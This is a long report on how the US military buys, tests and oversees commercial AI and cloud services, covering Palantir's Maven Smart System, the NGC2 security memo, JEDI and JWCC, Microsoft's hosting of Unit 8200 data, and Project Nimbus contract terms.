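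The third argument is that giving company employees clearances means more people know about classified work. OpenAI's agreement, for example, lets it send engineers to combatant commands. These engineers may notice sooner than officers that a model is performing badly, and their careers do not depend on the commander. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that when the military has several suppliers, users can compare the models' answers and learn that the systems differ in accuracy. Both the engineers and the comparisons improve oversight inside the military.

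Supplier employees who work on classified networks add little oversight for the public, because they have promised the government their silence. Even so, more than a dozen people in the United States and Israel spoke to The Washington Post about Minab for a story that also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). All of them insisted on anonymity. The reporters described them mostly as officials or people familiar with the events, so readers can't tell whether any worked for a supplier. Such leaks could also happen with a government-built system.

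Commercial supply probably did not make the use of AI in Iran more secret. But when a company's product moves onto a classified network, the company may lose its usual ability to monitor how people use it, fix problems and answer questions about it. The company's public reputation can still make the classified version look better checked than it is.

### Using AI to decide what is secret

The Pentagon wants AI to help manage classification. On October 5, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small-scale trial within six months, according to a memo that DefenseScoop reviewed (*Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, 2026). The trial will use the Automated Classification Management Environment, a set of tools that the Air Force developed. If the trial goes well, the system will become the Department's single reference for original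 classification decisions, which first make a piece of information secret. Until now, only specially designated officials have made these decisions.

Automating classification review could reduce secrecy. An Air Force notice in August described frequent over-classification, high error rates and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Feinberg's memo says that outdated procedures delay the release of important information and erode public trust. Josh Wallin, who studies AI at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, agreed that over-classification is a concern and that automation could help. But he warned that software could misclassify information faster than people do. Adversaries could also piece together a secret from many individually harmless documents if the military released them quickly.

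The effect will depend on how the software handles doubtful cases. Officials who wrongly release a secret can get into serious trouble, while those who wrongly withhold a harmless page rarely do. If the software learns from their past decisions, it may repeat their caution on a larger scale. The Pentagon did not immediately tell DefenseScoop which AI models it would use. If it chooses a commercial model, outsiders could test that model on public documents but could not check its decisions on documents that remain secret.

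## Can the military inspect, test and replace the AI it rents from Palantir and others?

Military testers and contracting officers can get security clearances, so classification need not stop them from examining a company's AI. They are limited by contracts, budgets and the Pentagon's own rules. In the best-documented case, the Maven Smart System, the military licenses the software from Palantir, does not own the code, and estimated in 2023 that building a replacement would take several years.

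### From a research contract to a permanent program

Palantir joined Project Maven soon after Google left and has been its main industry partner ever since, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The system Palantir built helps officers pick a target and a weapon, and now also lets them order the strike and watch the result on the same screen.

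In September 2020, Palantir competed under a general call for proposals and won a research contract worth up to $91.2 million. It adapted its existing data platform through field tests with the military. This history is public because officials later had to justify buying licenses without competition, which they did in Army Contracting Command's *Justification Review Document for Limited Sources Justification* (2023). They published the document with many passages blacked out. Poulson's *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* (2023) reports that the resulting five-month order was worth $13 million.

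The contracts and the number of users then grew quickly. The contract values below for 2024 and 2025 come from HigherGov, and the plan for 2024 comes from *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024). A senior Pentagon official gave the 2026 user counts at a conference covered in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

| Date | Agreement | Users |
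| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2020 | Research contract, up to $91.2 million, after a competition | Field tests |
| May 2023 | Five months of licenses, $13 million, no competition | Not public |
| May 2024 | Five-year contract, up to $480 million, one bid | Thousands planned, at five combatant commands |
| May 2025 | New ceiling of $1.275 billion on the same contract | More than 20,000 |
| January 2026 | Same contract | About 50,000 |
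| September 2026 | Deadline for making Maven a permanent program | More than 100,000 |

In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record", a permanent program with its own line in the defense budget. He promised it would bring rigorous testing standards and clear accountability, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said Maven had succeeded partly because it had so little structure, and that it lacked formal training because it was not yet a program of record. So tens of thousands of people were using Maven, some of them to choose targets in a war, before it had the structure a major military system normally has.

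### What the license covers

According to the Army's 2023 paper, under the terms the government and Palantir negotiated in 2020, "the Government does not own any rights to code developed in performance." The government keeps all rights to the data it puts into Maven. It also has "Government Purpose Rights" to any training data, AI models and code that it supplied and Palantir modified, which means it can let other contractors use them for government work.

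Suppose the Army gave Palantir the vehicle classifier from the drone-video example, and Palantir improved it. The Army could pass the improved version to a rival company for another military project. But if Palantir wrote new code to rank the flagged vehicles by importance, Palantir would own that code, and the Army could use it only while it had a license.

Toh and Mullins (2026) point out in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that taxpayers paid to develop a system that Palantir owns. That is true of the work under the 2020 contract, although Palantir brought the underlying platform with it and was very unlikely to sign that over for $91 million. Officials had a better chance of getting rights to the new code, because they were choosing among competing proposals and had more bargaining power than they have had since, but they got none of those rights.

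The military can find out whether a classifier works without seeing its code, because testers can measure its error rates if they have suitable footage, correct labels and permission to run it. But they need the code, or the company's help, to find out why it makes a mistake and to have someone else fix it. In 2023 the contracting officer wrote that only Palantir's staff had the knowledge to support the Maven licenses, and cited the company's more than 800 patents. The US immigration enforcement agency had already faced the same problem with its Palantir-based case system, which other vendors could not fix or modify because they had no access to the source code (ICE, 2019).

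Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, defended renting in September, saying that with a license the military does not have to worry about development and can keep improving the product during the license period, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). This is an advantage for software that needs constant updates, but it also leaves the Pentagon with fewer people who know how the software works.

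### Who defines a target?

Palantir calls the data model in its software an "ontology", a set of definitions that turns incoming records into things a user can act on. A radar signal, a box on a drone image and a line in a database might all become a single "vehicle" with a location, an owner and a status. The definitions also determine what a user can do with the vehicle, such as propose it as a target.

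Many of these definitions contain military judgments, such as how much evidence it takes to mark a vehicle as hostile, which source to believe when two disagree, and whether users see how old a record is. If the model has a field for a building's owner but none for the date of the last check, users can't tell a ten-year-old entry from one made yesterday. This could matter in a case like Minab, where US records reportedly still listed a school as a Revolutionary Guard site.

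An official who tested only the AI models would miss all this. For example, a classifier could label every vehicle correctly while the data model treated any truck near a certain building as hostile. Overseers therefore need to be able to read and change the definitions, whoever wrote them. The unredacted parts of the 2023 paper do not make clear who owns the definitions.

The data model also makes Palantir hard to replace. The government owns its data and could give it to another company, but that company would have to rebuild the connections among the sources. Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to Katrina Manson's reporting, cited by CSIS. The contracting officer rejected the competing systems in 2023 partly because they would have needed dozens, if not hundreds, of additional data connections.

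### How hard is it to switch?

After a dispute with Anthropic in 2026, the Pentagon had difficulty replacing even the AI model inside Maven, which should be easier than replacing Maven itself because Palantir says its software can run many companies' models. Maven used Anthropic's Claude, and President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, said the Department had depended on a single AI vendor and could not easily start using other models, because connecting them to classified systems takes a lot of work. In late October, Toh and Mullins wrote that the military was still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems, but at least some of the reports they link to are from March.

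Replacing the whole platform would take much longer. The estimate of several years came from officials justifying a purchase from Palantir, who had a reason to emphasize the difficulty. But they made it when the order covered five months of licenses, and Maven now has more than 100,000 users. Feinberg wants AI to be central to CJADC2, the Pentagon's plan for connecting its sensors, weapons and commanders. A former senior defense official said that making Maven the main platform for CJADC2 "would lock them in for a decade", according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026).

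France's foreign intelligence service is dropping Palantir for a French alternative, which suggests that a customer can leave if it has something to move to. Poland, by contrast, has just bought Palantir's Maven Smart System, as Adamowski (2026) reported on November 30 in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*.

The US Army has tied itself more closely to Palantir. In August 2025 it combined 75 contracts into one agreement with the company worth up to $10 billion over ten years, according to Axios' *Palantir's $10 billion Army contract continues its D.C. win streak* (2025). The Army promised consistent data rights and an open system design in its notice. An auditor would probably find one agreement easier to follow than dozens with varying terms. But Feinberg has ordered all the Maven contracts moved to this agreement, and HigherGov lists a Maven order under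 it as "Not Competed". The Army may get better terms, but Palantir's rivals have fewer chances to bid.

Palantir can also challenge an agency that would rather not buy from it. In May 2026 it filed a protest against the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the databases at issue in the Minab strike. According to Axios, the company argued that the agency was breaking the law by refusing to consider a commercial product for its new data analysis system.

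### "Funding Palantir"

In a one-page memo on August 4, 2026, Feinberg told the Pentagon's acquisition chief and comptroller to fund up to $243.9 million of Palantir's services through March 2027 and to look for more money to cover the period through the end of 2028. He did not specify the products or where the money would come from (Vincent 2026, *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*). He praised Palantir for helping the Department understand delays in producing munitions, so the money is probably for factory and supply software, not Maven.

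Federal law requires competition by default for contracts like these. It allows exceptions, for example when the need is urgent or only one company can do the work, but a contracting officer must justify the exception in writing and certify that the justification is accurate. Wakeman (2026) points out in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* that Feinberg did not cite any exception or mention the requirement.

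This does not show that anyone broke the law, because the memo is not a contract and officials could still write the justification before they spend the money. Greg Williams of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, accepted that Feinberg might only have been asking his staff for ideas, according to The Next Web's *A Pentagon memo tells staff to spend $244m with Palantir*. A Department official called such memos "standard practice" and said they were "not exclusive to any single vendor", but declined to give Vincent an example involving another company.

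The order of events is still a concern, because officials are supposed to decide what they need and look for suppliers before concluding that only one company will do. The 2023 Maven paper described about two years of market research, and it also revealed to the public that the government has no rights to the code. When the Pentagon's second-ranking official names the supplier first, a contracting officer will find it hard to conclude that another company could do the job.

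Federal agencies have committed $3.2 billion to Palantir since 2024, roughly half of it through contracts that nobody else bid on, according to data cited by The Next Web. In the first half of 2026, 14.8 percent of all federal contract awards were non-competitive.

### The Army's warning about its own network

The Army is replacing many separate command systems with one network, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). In July 2025 it chose Anduril, leading a team that included Palantir and Microsoft, to build a $100 million prototype under an "other transaction" agreement. Seven weeks later Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army's information office, told colleagues to treat the system as a "very high risk".

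"We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote, adding that the Army could not verify that the software was secure. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters story, reports that any authorized user could open all the applications and data, whatever their clearance, and that the system kept no log of what they did. The system also ran other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed to be examined.

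Anduril called the memo an "outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the problems as part of normal development. Palantir said that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform." The flaws Chiulli counted were in other companies' applications, so that may be true, but Palantir's statement does not address his complaints about access and missing logs. Chiulli's supervisor, Leonel Garciga, said the memo was part of a process for finding and fixing security problems.

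Garciga has a point, since a prototype is expected to have faults and an Army official found these within weeks. The use of contractors did not prevent inspection. But Chiulli also blamed the way the Army was running the project. He wrote that people seemed to be hurrying to add new features while nobody properly supervised the work, according to Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

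The public learned of the memo because someone gave it to Breaking Defense. Palantir's shares were down more than 7 percent on the afternoon the Reuters story appeared. Investors would not have reacted this way to a similar memo about software written by Army engineers, because the Army has no shares. By December, Congress was considering withholding half of the network's funding until it had proof that the system worked, according to The Washington Times (2025).

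In July 2026 the Army declared the network ready to expand. It also chose Anduril to lead the shared data layer under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion, and Lockheed Martin, which had been testing a rival version, was left to install Anduril's product (DefenseScoop, 2026). The Army requires an open design so that any supplier can upgrade the hardware and software. This should make the individual applications, now more than 40, easy to replace. The shared data layer will probably be much harder to replace, for the same reasons as Maven's data model.

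In *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (Axios, 2026), Army leaders said that cybersecurity shaped the platform from the beginning and that they excluded vendors who could not meet the requirements. These claims are hard to reconcile with what Chiulli found in 2025. The Army may well have fixed the problems since then, but the public evidence for that comes mainly from the Army and its contractor.

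### How testing works, and what has weakened it

New military software normally goes through several checks. A security official decides whether to grant it an authority to operate, which allows it to run on a military network. Developmental testing looks for design faults while developers can still fix them cheaply. Operational testing then examines whether the system works for ordinary troops in realistic combat conditions.

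Developmental testers might run labeled footage through the vehicle classifier and count the errors. Operational testers would give it to a tired crew in bad weather, have someone camouflage the trucks, and watch whether the crew checked the classifier's flags or just accepted them. The classifier could fail this test even if it did well on the first.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees this last stage for major systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth halved the office's staff, and the Pentagon's 2027 budget request then proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In the same summer, a Senate committee drafted a bill that would give the office new duties, including testing whether autonomous weapons and military AI keep working against an enemy that adapts.

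The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which also ordered "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts, lists testing, certification and authority to operate among the "blockers" to remove. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. Hegseth said the Department now treated barriers such as testing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

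The strategy also calls for the Department to be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion in future purchases. Each new model may fail in different ways, so test results for the old model only partly predict how the new one will perform. Thirty days is enough to run standard question sets but leaves little time for realistic exercises with troops.

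Officials have a reasonable case for going faster. Stanley said that getting from an initial call for proposals to permission to run on a network "could be 18 months". Troops may be using older and less secure software while they wait. The board also cannot waive laws. But *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a 2026 law article, warns that the Pentagon is giving officials more power to waive rules while it loses the experienced purchasing staff who would know when a rule should not be waived.

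The office of the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering is now responsible both for speeding up approvals and for deciding whether Maven is secure enough to run on military networks. Hegseth put the barrier-removal team there, and two months later Feinberg told the undersecretary's organization to take over the Maven decision. These roles conflict, though the office may still make security decisions carefully.

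Congress has made prices harder to check by raising the contract size above which companies must certify their costs. The contracting officer for Maven in 2023 did not require certified data because the licenses were a "commercial item". *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (Toh and Gledhill, 2025) gives examples of what can happen without such checks. One parts supplier kept 95 percent of its military contracts below the threshold, and Boeing charged the Air Force more than 80 times the commercial price for soap dispensers.

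Cost data would show what the Pentagon is paying for, which is otherwise hard to judge when there is only one bidder, but they would not show whether a classifier mistakes tractors for tanks. Toh and Gledhill also worried about a 2025 Senate proposal to let some programs rely more on the companies' own tests.

### Choices the contractors did not force

Some of these limits did come from using Palantir. The company would not have given away a platform it already sold, and no rival could maintain software whose code it could not read. Once thousands of people depended on Maven, replacing it was bound to be slow.

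The rest were government decisions. Hegseth cut the testing staff, and his Department proposed the smaller budget and created the board that can waive rules. Congress loosened the cost rules. Officials accepted a contract without rights to new code, and Feinberg wrote a memo that named a supplier without giving a reason for skipping competition.

Some contractors favored these choices, though they did not force them. Toh and Gledhill write that the defense industry has long complained about these rules, that technology companies have also asked for changes, and that the industry donated heavily to the leaders of the armed services committees in the 2024 election cycle. Two sources told Vincent that Business Operators for National Defense, a Pentagon program that places private-sector executives in military purchasing, influenced Feinberg's memo.

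Testing cuts also do more damage when the military rents its software, because the engineers who know how it works are employed by the seller. If the Army had written the classifier itself, it would still employ those engineers after losing its independent testers.

### Paying the labs to forecast their own risks

The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI make the companies advisers as well as suppliers. According to The Intercept, the companies were to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", which means predicting the dangers that future AI models might pose. The reason given in the contracts is that the labs have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and can help the Pentagon avoid being surprised by the next generation of models.

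Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that trusting companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. She would prefer independent assessments. A lab hoping to sell its next model to the Pentagon has a reason to play down risks that might delay the sale, and to make the model sound too powerful for the Pentagon to pass up. The lab's forecasts are hard to check until the model exists, and by then the Pentagon may have bought it.

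The labs know things that nobody else does because they are training the next models. They have also published embarrassing findings about their own products, including the break-ins to other companies' networks that Khlaaf cited. Refusing their advice would leave the Pentagon knowing less. The clause would be much less worrying if the Department treated the forecasts as leads and had enough testers of its own to follow them up. Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone checks the forecasts, because the government blacked out the descriptions of what the labs had to deliver.

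### What one shared platform can record

Supporters of Maven can argue that it makes the military's decisions easier to review. Stanley said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that staff used to analyze data. CSIS describes analysts comparing the outputs of disconnected systems, including printouts from terminals in different places. Anyone investigating a bad strike would have had to piece together evidence from all those systems.

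A single platform could record which images an analyst opened, who confirmed or changed the AI's label, and how long the commander looked at the evidence before approving the strike. Such records would make it much easier to check Hegseth's assurance that "humans make decisions" in the Iran war. Maven already lets users review its AI models' labels.

A shared platform does not keep such records automatically, and the NGC2 prototype had no logs at all. Somebody has to require them, and on a classified network only cleared investigators could read them. An error in a shared platform's data model also reaches every command at once, with fewer people to notice it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in an Army corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000.

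The bill the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would require autonomous and AI systems to keep records of the data and logic they use to select targets. It would also set up a database of failures and near misses.

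## What can a cloud provider see of the military work it hosts?

A cloud provider charges by use, so it keeps detailed records of what each military customer consumes. It can learn a lot about a project's scale from these records, but very little about its purpose.

### What the provider's records contain

If the brigade from the drone-video example moves its footage and vehicle classifier to a commercial cloud, the provider knows which unit opened the account, who pays the bill and which data center holds the files. It also measures how many terabytes the brigade uploads and how many processors the classifier uses, of what kind and for how long. If the brigade also uses one of the provider's ready-made AI services, such as translation or image recognition, the bill normally lists that service by name.

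An employee with access to these records could work out that an Army unit processes most of its data at night and doubled its cloud use in March, but not whether the unit uses the classifier's flags to pick targets.

Whether the provider can read the files depends mainly on who holds the encryption key, the secret number that makes scrambled data readable. If the provider holds it, its engineers could technically watch the footage, and only contracts, access controls and company rules stop them. If the brigade scrambles the files before uploading them and keeps the key, the provider cannot read them, and neither can anyone who obtains them from the provider with a court order.

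However, software usually has to unscramble data to work on it. For an AI service to translate a recording, for example, the customer must let the provider's machines handle a readable copy, though the provider's staff need not have access to it. Some newer processors can hide data from the machine's owner even while working on it, which further limits what the provider can see.

On a network cut off from the internet, the provider may not receive even metered usage data. After it delivers the equipment and software, it learns only what the customer or cleared on-site staff report.

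A provider's staff can learn more about the military work it hosts than its usage meters record. Engineers who help a military unit set up its cloud will hear what the unit wants to do with it, whether or not they tell headquarters.

### What rival bidders exposed about the Pentagon's cloud

The Pentagon's first attempt at a department-wide cloud contract was the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI). It left an unusually large public record, mostly because companies fought over the contract.

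In July 2018 the Department asked for offers on a single contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Oracle protested to GAO 11 days later, and IBM followed in October. GAO rejected both protests, and Oracle then sued and lost. Oracle also sent the inspector general a series of letters accusing former officials of misconduct. In July 2019, when only Amazon and Microsoft were still competing, President Trump promised to "take a very long look" at the contract because other companies had complained to him, according to *Lawmakers to Trump* (Superville and O'Brien, 2019).

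Microsoft won the contract that October, and Amazon sued, alleging that it had lost because of White House pressure. In February 2020 a judge halted the work, concluding that Amazon could probably show that the Pentagon had wrongly evaluated one part of Microsoft's proposal.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* (2020) is 313 pages long, with few deletions. Two members of Congress had requested a review, and investigators went through 31 gigabytes of email and interviewed more than 80 people. They concluded that choosing a single contractor was lawful and that the selection process had followed the rules. They also substantiated misconduct allegations against two officials. One was accused of working on JEDI while negotiating a job with Amazon, and the other of taking part while holding a financial interest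 in Microsoft. The Pentagon had also wrongly sent Amazon some of Microsoft's proprietary information.

The investigators could not settle the question about the White House because Pentagon lawyers, citing a presidential privilege, told several witnesses not to answer. The officials who evaluated the bids said that nobody had pressured them. After a FOIA request, the DoD Office of Inspector General also published the files behind its findings, in *JEDI Documents*.

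This is much more than the public usually learns about a military technology contract, but it concerns only how the Pentagon bought the cloud. The DoD Office of Inspector General did not examine whether Microsoft's proposal was better than Amazon's or how the armed forces would use the cloud.

Lawsuits between bidders tend not to close this gap. A company that loses a contract has to show that officials broke a purchasing rule, so its lawyers look for scoring sheets, prices and contacts between officials and competitors. Whether the Army will use the servers for payroll or for targeting doesn't affect whether officials scored an offer fairly, and nobody has used the servers yet. The loser also has little reason to object to a military use, since it hoped to host the same work.

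### What the Pentagon publishes about cloud orders

The Pentagon eventually replaced JEDI with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), a contract that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared since December 2022. It covers unclassified, secret and top-secret data, according to Fortune (2022). Including all four companies also removed their main motive for the kind of lawsuit that had exposed JEDI's paperwork.

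Under JWCC, a military agency buys cloud services by placing a task order with one of the four companies. The public mostly gets totals for these orders. In August 2023 an official announced the first total, 13 orders worth over $200 million, according to Defense News (2023). Perez reported for the trade publication MeriTalk that orders had passed $3.9 billion by the end of the 2025 fiscal year, but the official who discussed the figure did not give the number of orders for each military service. In June 2026 the Department of the Navy (2026) announced orders with all four companies. The announcement described easier buying and more reliable connections but no particular uses.

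The public record of an individual order can give an exact price without showing what the military will use the services for. OrangeSlices' *AWS awarded $398M Missile Defense Agency (MDA) Cloud Environment Off-Premise Segment 2* (2026) reproduces the official data on one of the larger orders. The Missile Defense Agency will pay Amazon $397,588,352.08 over two and a half years for work at several levels of secrecy, including top secret. Artificial intelligence appears in a long list of services that also includes systems for moving data across security levels and "Anything as a Service". The notice connects the order to research, testing and a next-generation missile defense effort, but a reader cannot tell whether the AI will help track missiles or sort engineering documents.

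Amazon was the only bidder for that order, so there was no losing bidder to sue the Pentagon. Federal law also bars most protests over smaller task orders. Competition therefore produces far more documents when the Pentagon chooses its suppliers than after the military begins using what it bought.

The next version of the contract might produce more disclosures. In May 2026 the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs JWCC, announced that it would split the successor into three contracts, according to its *JWCC Draft Performance Work Statement (PWS)* (2026). One is for the largest cloud companies, one is mainly for software and smaller clouds, and one is for small businesses and newcomers. *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agency asked for offers in September on the core contract, worth up to $21.6 billion. More competitors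 make protests more likely, and protests would bring more disclosures about price and fairness, but they would not give anyone a new way to learn how the military uses the cloud.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In May 2025, after press reports and staff protests about its work for the Israeli military, Microsoft announced that two reviews had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its cloud platform, Azure, or its AI to harm people in Gaza. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents.

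Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what work the Israeli defense ministry runs on other companies' clouds. According to Fortune, Microsoft did not tell reporters whether it had consulted the Israeli military. Although Microsoft disclosed the limits on what it can see, many readers will have taken "no evidence" to mean more than that a search of limited records found nothing.

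Less than three months later, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets published an investigation based on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the NSA, had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls into a separate area of Azure that Microsoft engineers had helped build. By July 2025, 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data were on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. Three intelligence sources said the army had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Others said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

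The reporters converted the 11,500 terabytes into about 200 million hours of audio, but the same space would hold roughly 5 million hours of drone video at 5 megabits per second, or a very large collection of office backups. Microsoft's accountants could tell from the volume that the customer was storing an enormous amount of data, but only people who knew the project could say that it was phone calls. Nobody could determine how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200 and how much to other parts of the army.

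Some Microsoft employees probably had a good idea of what the unit was storing. The leaked documents describe daily contact between the company's engineers and the unit, and some of the engineers had served in it. Microsoft's Israeli managers knew that the unit was running out of space for audio files, and one intelligence source said of them, "You don't have to be a genius to figure it out." Microsoft said that its work with the unit was about cybersecurity and that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

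Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. Seven weeks after the article appeared, Microsoft's president told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had found evidence supporting parts of it, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. This is hard to reconcile with the Israeli military's denial. Microsoft disabled specific storage and AI services for one unit of the ministry but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

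The investigators never opened the customer's files. They used Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents and messages, much of which had presumably existed when the earlier reviews found nothing. The difference this time was the accusation, which now named a unit, a country and a kind of data. Smith thanked the Guardian because some of its sources had information Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments. Billing records are good for checking a specific allegation but much less likely to prompt one.

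Microsoft also acted without proof of what the files contained. According to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, the company gave the ministry a chance to show that it had used the disabled services in line with the terms of service. A provider that cannot look inside an account can still ask the customer to explain how it uses the service, and can cut the service off if the explanation falls short, but only if the contract allows it.

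The summary left the findings of September 2025 unchanged and announced five changes, including stricter review before national security contracts, an anonymous channel for employees' concerns, and a review of how Microsoft manages staff security clearances in certain countries outside the United States. The summary does not give a reason for the clearance review, but a likely one is that an Israeli employee with a clearance may know things about a customer that Israeli law forbids telling headquarters.

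According to the Israeli newspaper Globes, Microsoft headquarters had investigated whether the Israeli subsidiary was open enough about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. The head of Microsoft Israel left in May 2026, as did several managers in its governance division. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026), which relays the Globes report, notes that Microsoft's summary mentions none of these departures.

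### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon have hosted Israeli government data since 2021 under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with an initial term of seven years. The Ministry of Defense and the army are customers. Israel's two leading state-owned arms makers must also buy cloud services through it, according to The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024). Google says Nimbus is not aimed at "highly sensitive, classified or military workloads".

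Before bidding on Project Nimbus, Google concluded in an internal report that it would have "very limited visibility" into the work it hosted. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) quotes the report at length. Google could not restrict what information Israel's defense ministry or security service moved to its cloud. A consultancy hired by Google recommended withholding machine learning tools from the Israeli military, but Google later offered its full set of AI tools to Israeli state customers, including the ministry. Google expected a cloud region in Israel to bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, including sales to banks and other companies.

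Google also planned a team of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive information from the government that they could not share with the rest of Google.

The strictest terms became public in October 2025 through leaked Finance Ministry documents that included a final version of the contract. The Wire, an Indian news site, reprinted +972 Magazine's account of them. The companies may not restrict Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service, and they face financial penalties if they do. Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. The companies' acceptance of these conditions reportedly helped them beat Microsoft to the contract. If so, competition between bidders rewarded companies for giving up the power to object, and it did not reveal how the military would use the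 cloud.

The documents also describe a coded payment that Google or Amazon must make to Israel if a foreign court orders them to hand over Israeli data and forbids them to say so. The sum matches the dialing code of the court's country, so an American order would mean 1,000 shekels and an Italian one 3,900, due within 24 hours of handing over the data. If a payment that identifies the country would break the court's order, the company must pay 100,000 shekels instead. A prosecutor who obtained the data in secret therefore could not count on the suspect's government remaining unaware of it.

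Both companies deny evading their legal obligations, and neither answered when reporters asked whether it had ever used the code. Israel's Finance Ministry called the suggestion that it compels companies to break the law "baseless", but would not discuss the terms because they are confidential. Google declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted, and says its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern the contract. However, The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) found that Google's general terms of service do not cover the contract. The reported terms are probably accurate, since the leaked papers include the contract itself and the companies have not disputed specific clauses.

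Amazon told the reporters that it does not "have visibility into their workloads". Even if that is true, the company must know how much storage and computing the Israeli government buys, because it sends the bills. It might also be able to tell whether a military customer's storage suddenly grew by thousands of terabytes, which is relevant because intelligence sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move its recordings from Microsoft to Amazon.

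Outsiders have had little success in getting answers since then. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, first wrote to Google and Amazon in late 2024. EFF's *Google and Amazon* (2026), published in April, reports that Amazon ignored the letters and that Google repeatedly promised a reply but had not sent a meaningful one. According to Globes, the Israeli defense ministry has moved much of its cloud work to these two companies and plans to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026.

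### Who found out, who could judge and who could stop it

| Case | Who found out | Who could judge | Who could stop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JEDI and JWCC | Rival bidders, judges and the inspector general, and through them the public | Judges and the inspector general, but only whether the purchase was fair and lawful | A judge halted JEDI. Stopping a particular use is up to the military or Congress |
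| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Reporters, from leaked documents and insiders | Microsoft, partly, from its own business records | Microsoft, but only on its own cloud |
| Project Nimbus | Reporters, from leaks that cover the terms better than the uses | Israeli officials. Google expected to see very little | The Israeli government. The companies would have to break the contract |

Microsoft was the only provider in the table that stopped a military use, and the customer apparently moved its data elsewhere, much as Project Maven continued with another supplier after Google left. Microsoft's decision did publicly establish that one company considered the use unacceptable. Under Nimbus, Amazon could not easily have refused the recordings.

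The unit's own servers had room only for the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, but Azure let it store the calls of millions. Microsoft therefore helped create the surveillance that its records later helped confirm. The Israeli army might have managed without Azure, since one source told +972 Magazine that buying servers would have been considerably cheaper. If it had, reporters could still have found intelligence officers willing to talk, but there would have been no leaked Microsoft documents and no company to confirm part of the story or cut off the service.

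Commercial hosting can also bring in foreign regulators. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was working on a similar law. Microsoft nevertheless kept most of the Israeli military's data in the Netherlands.

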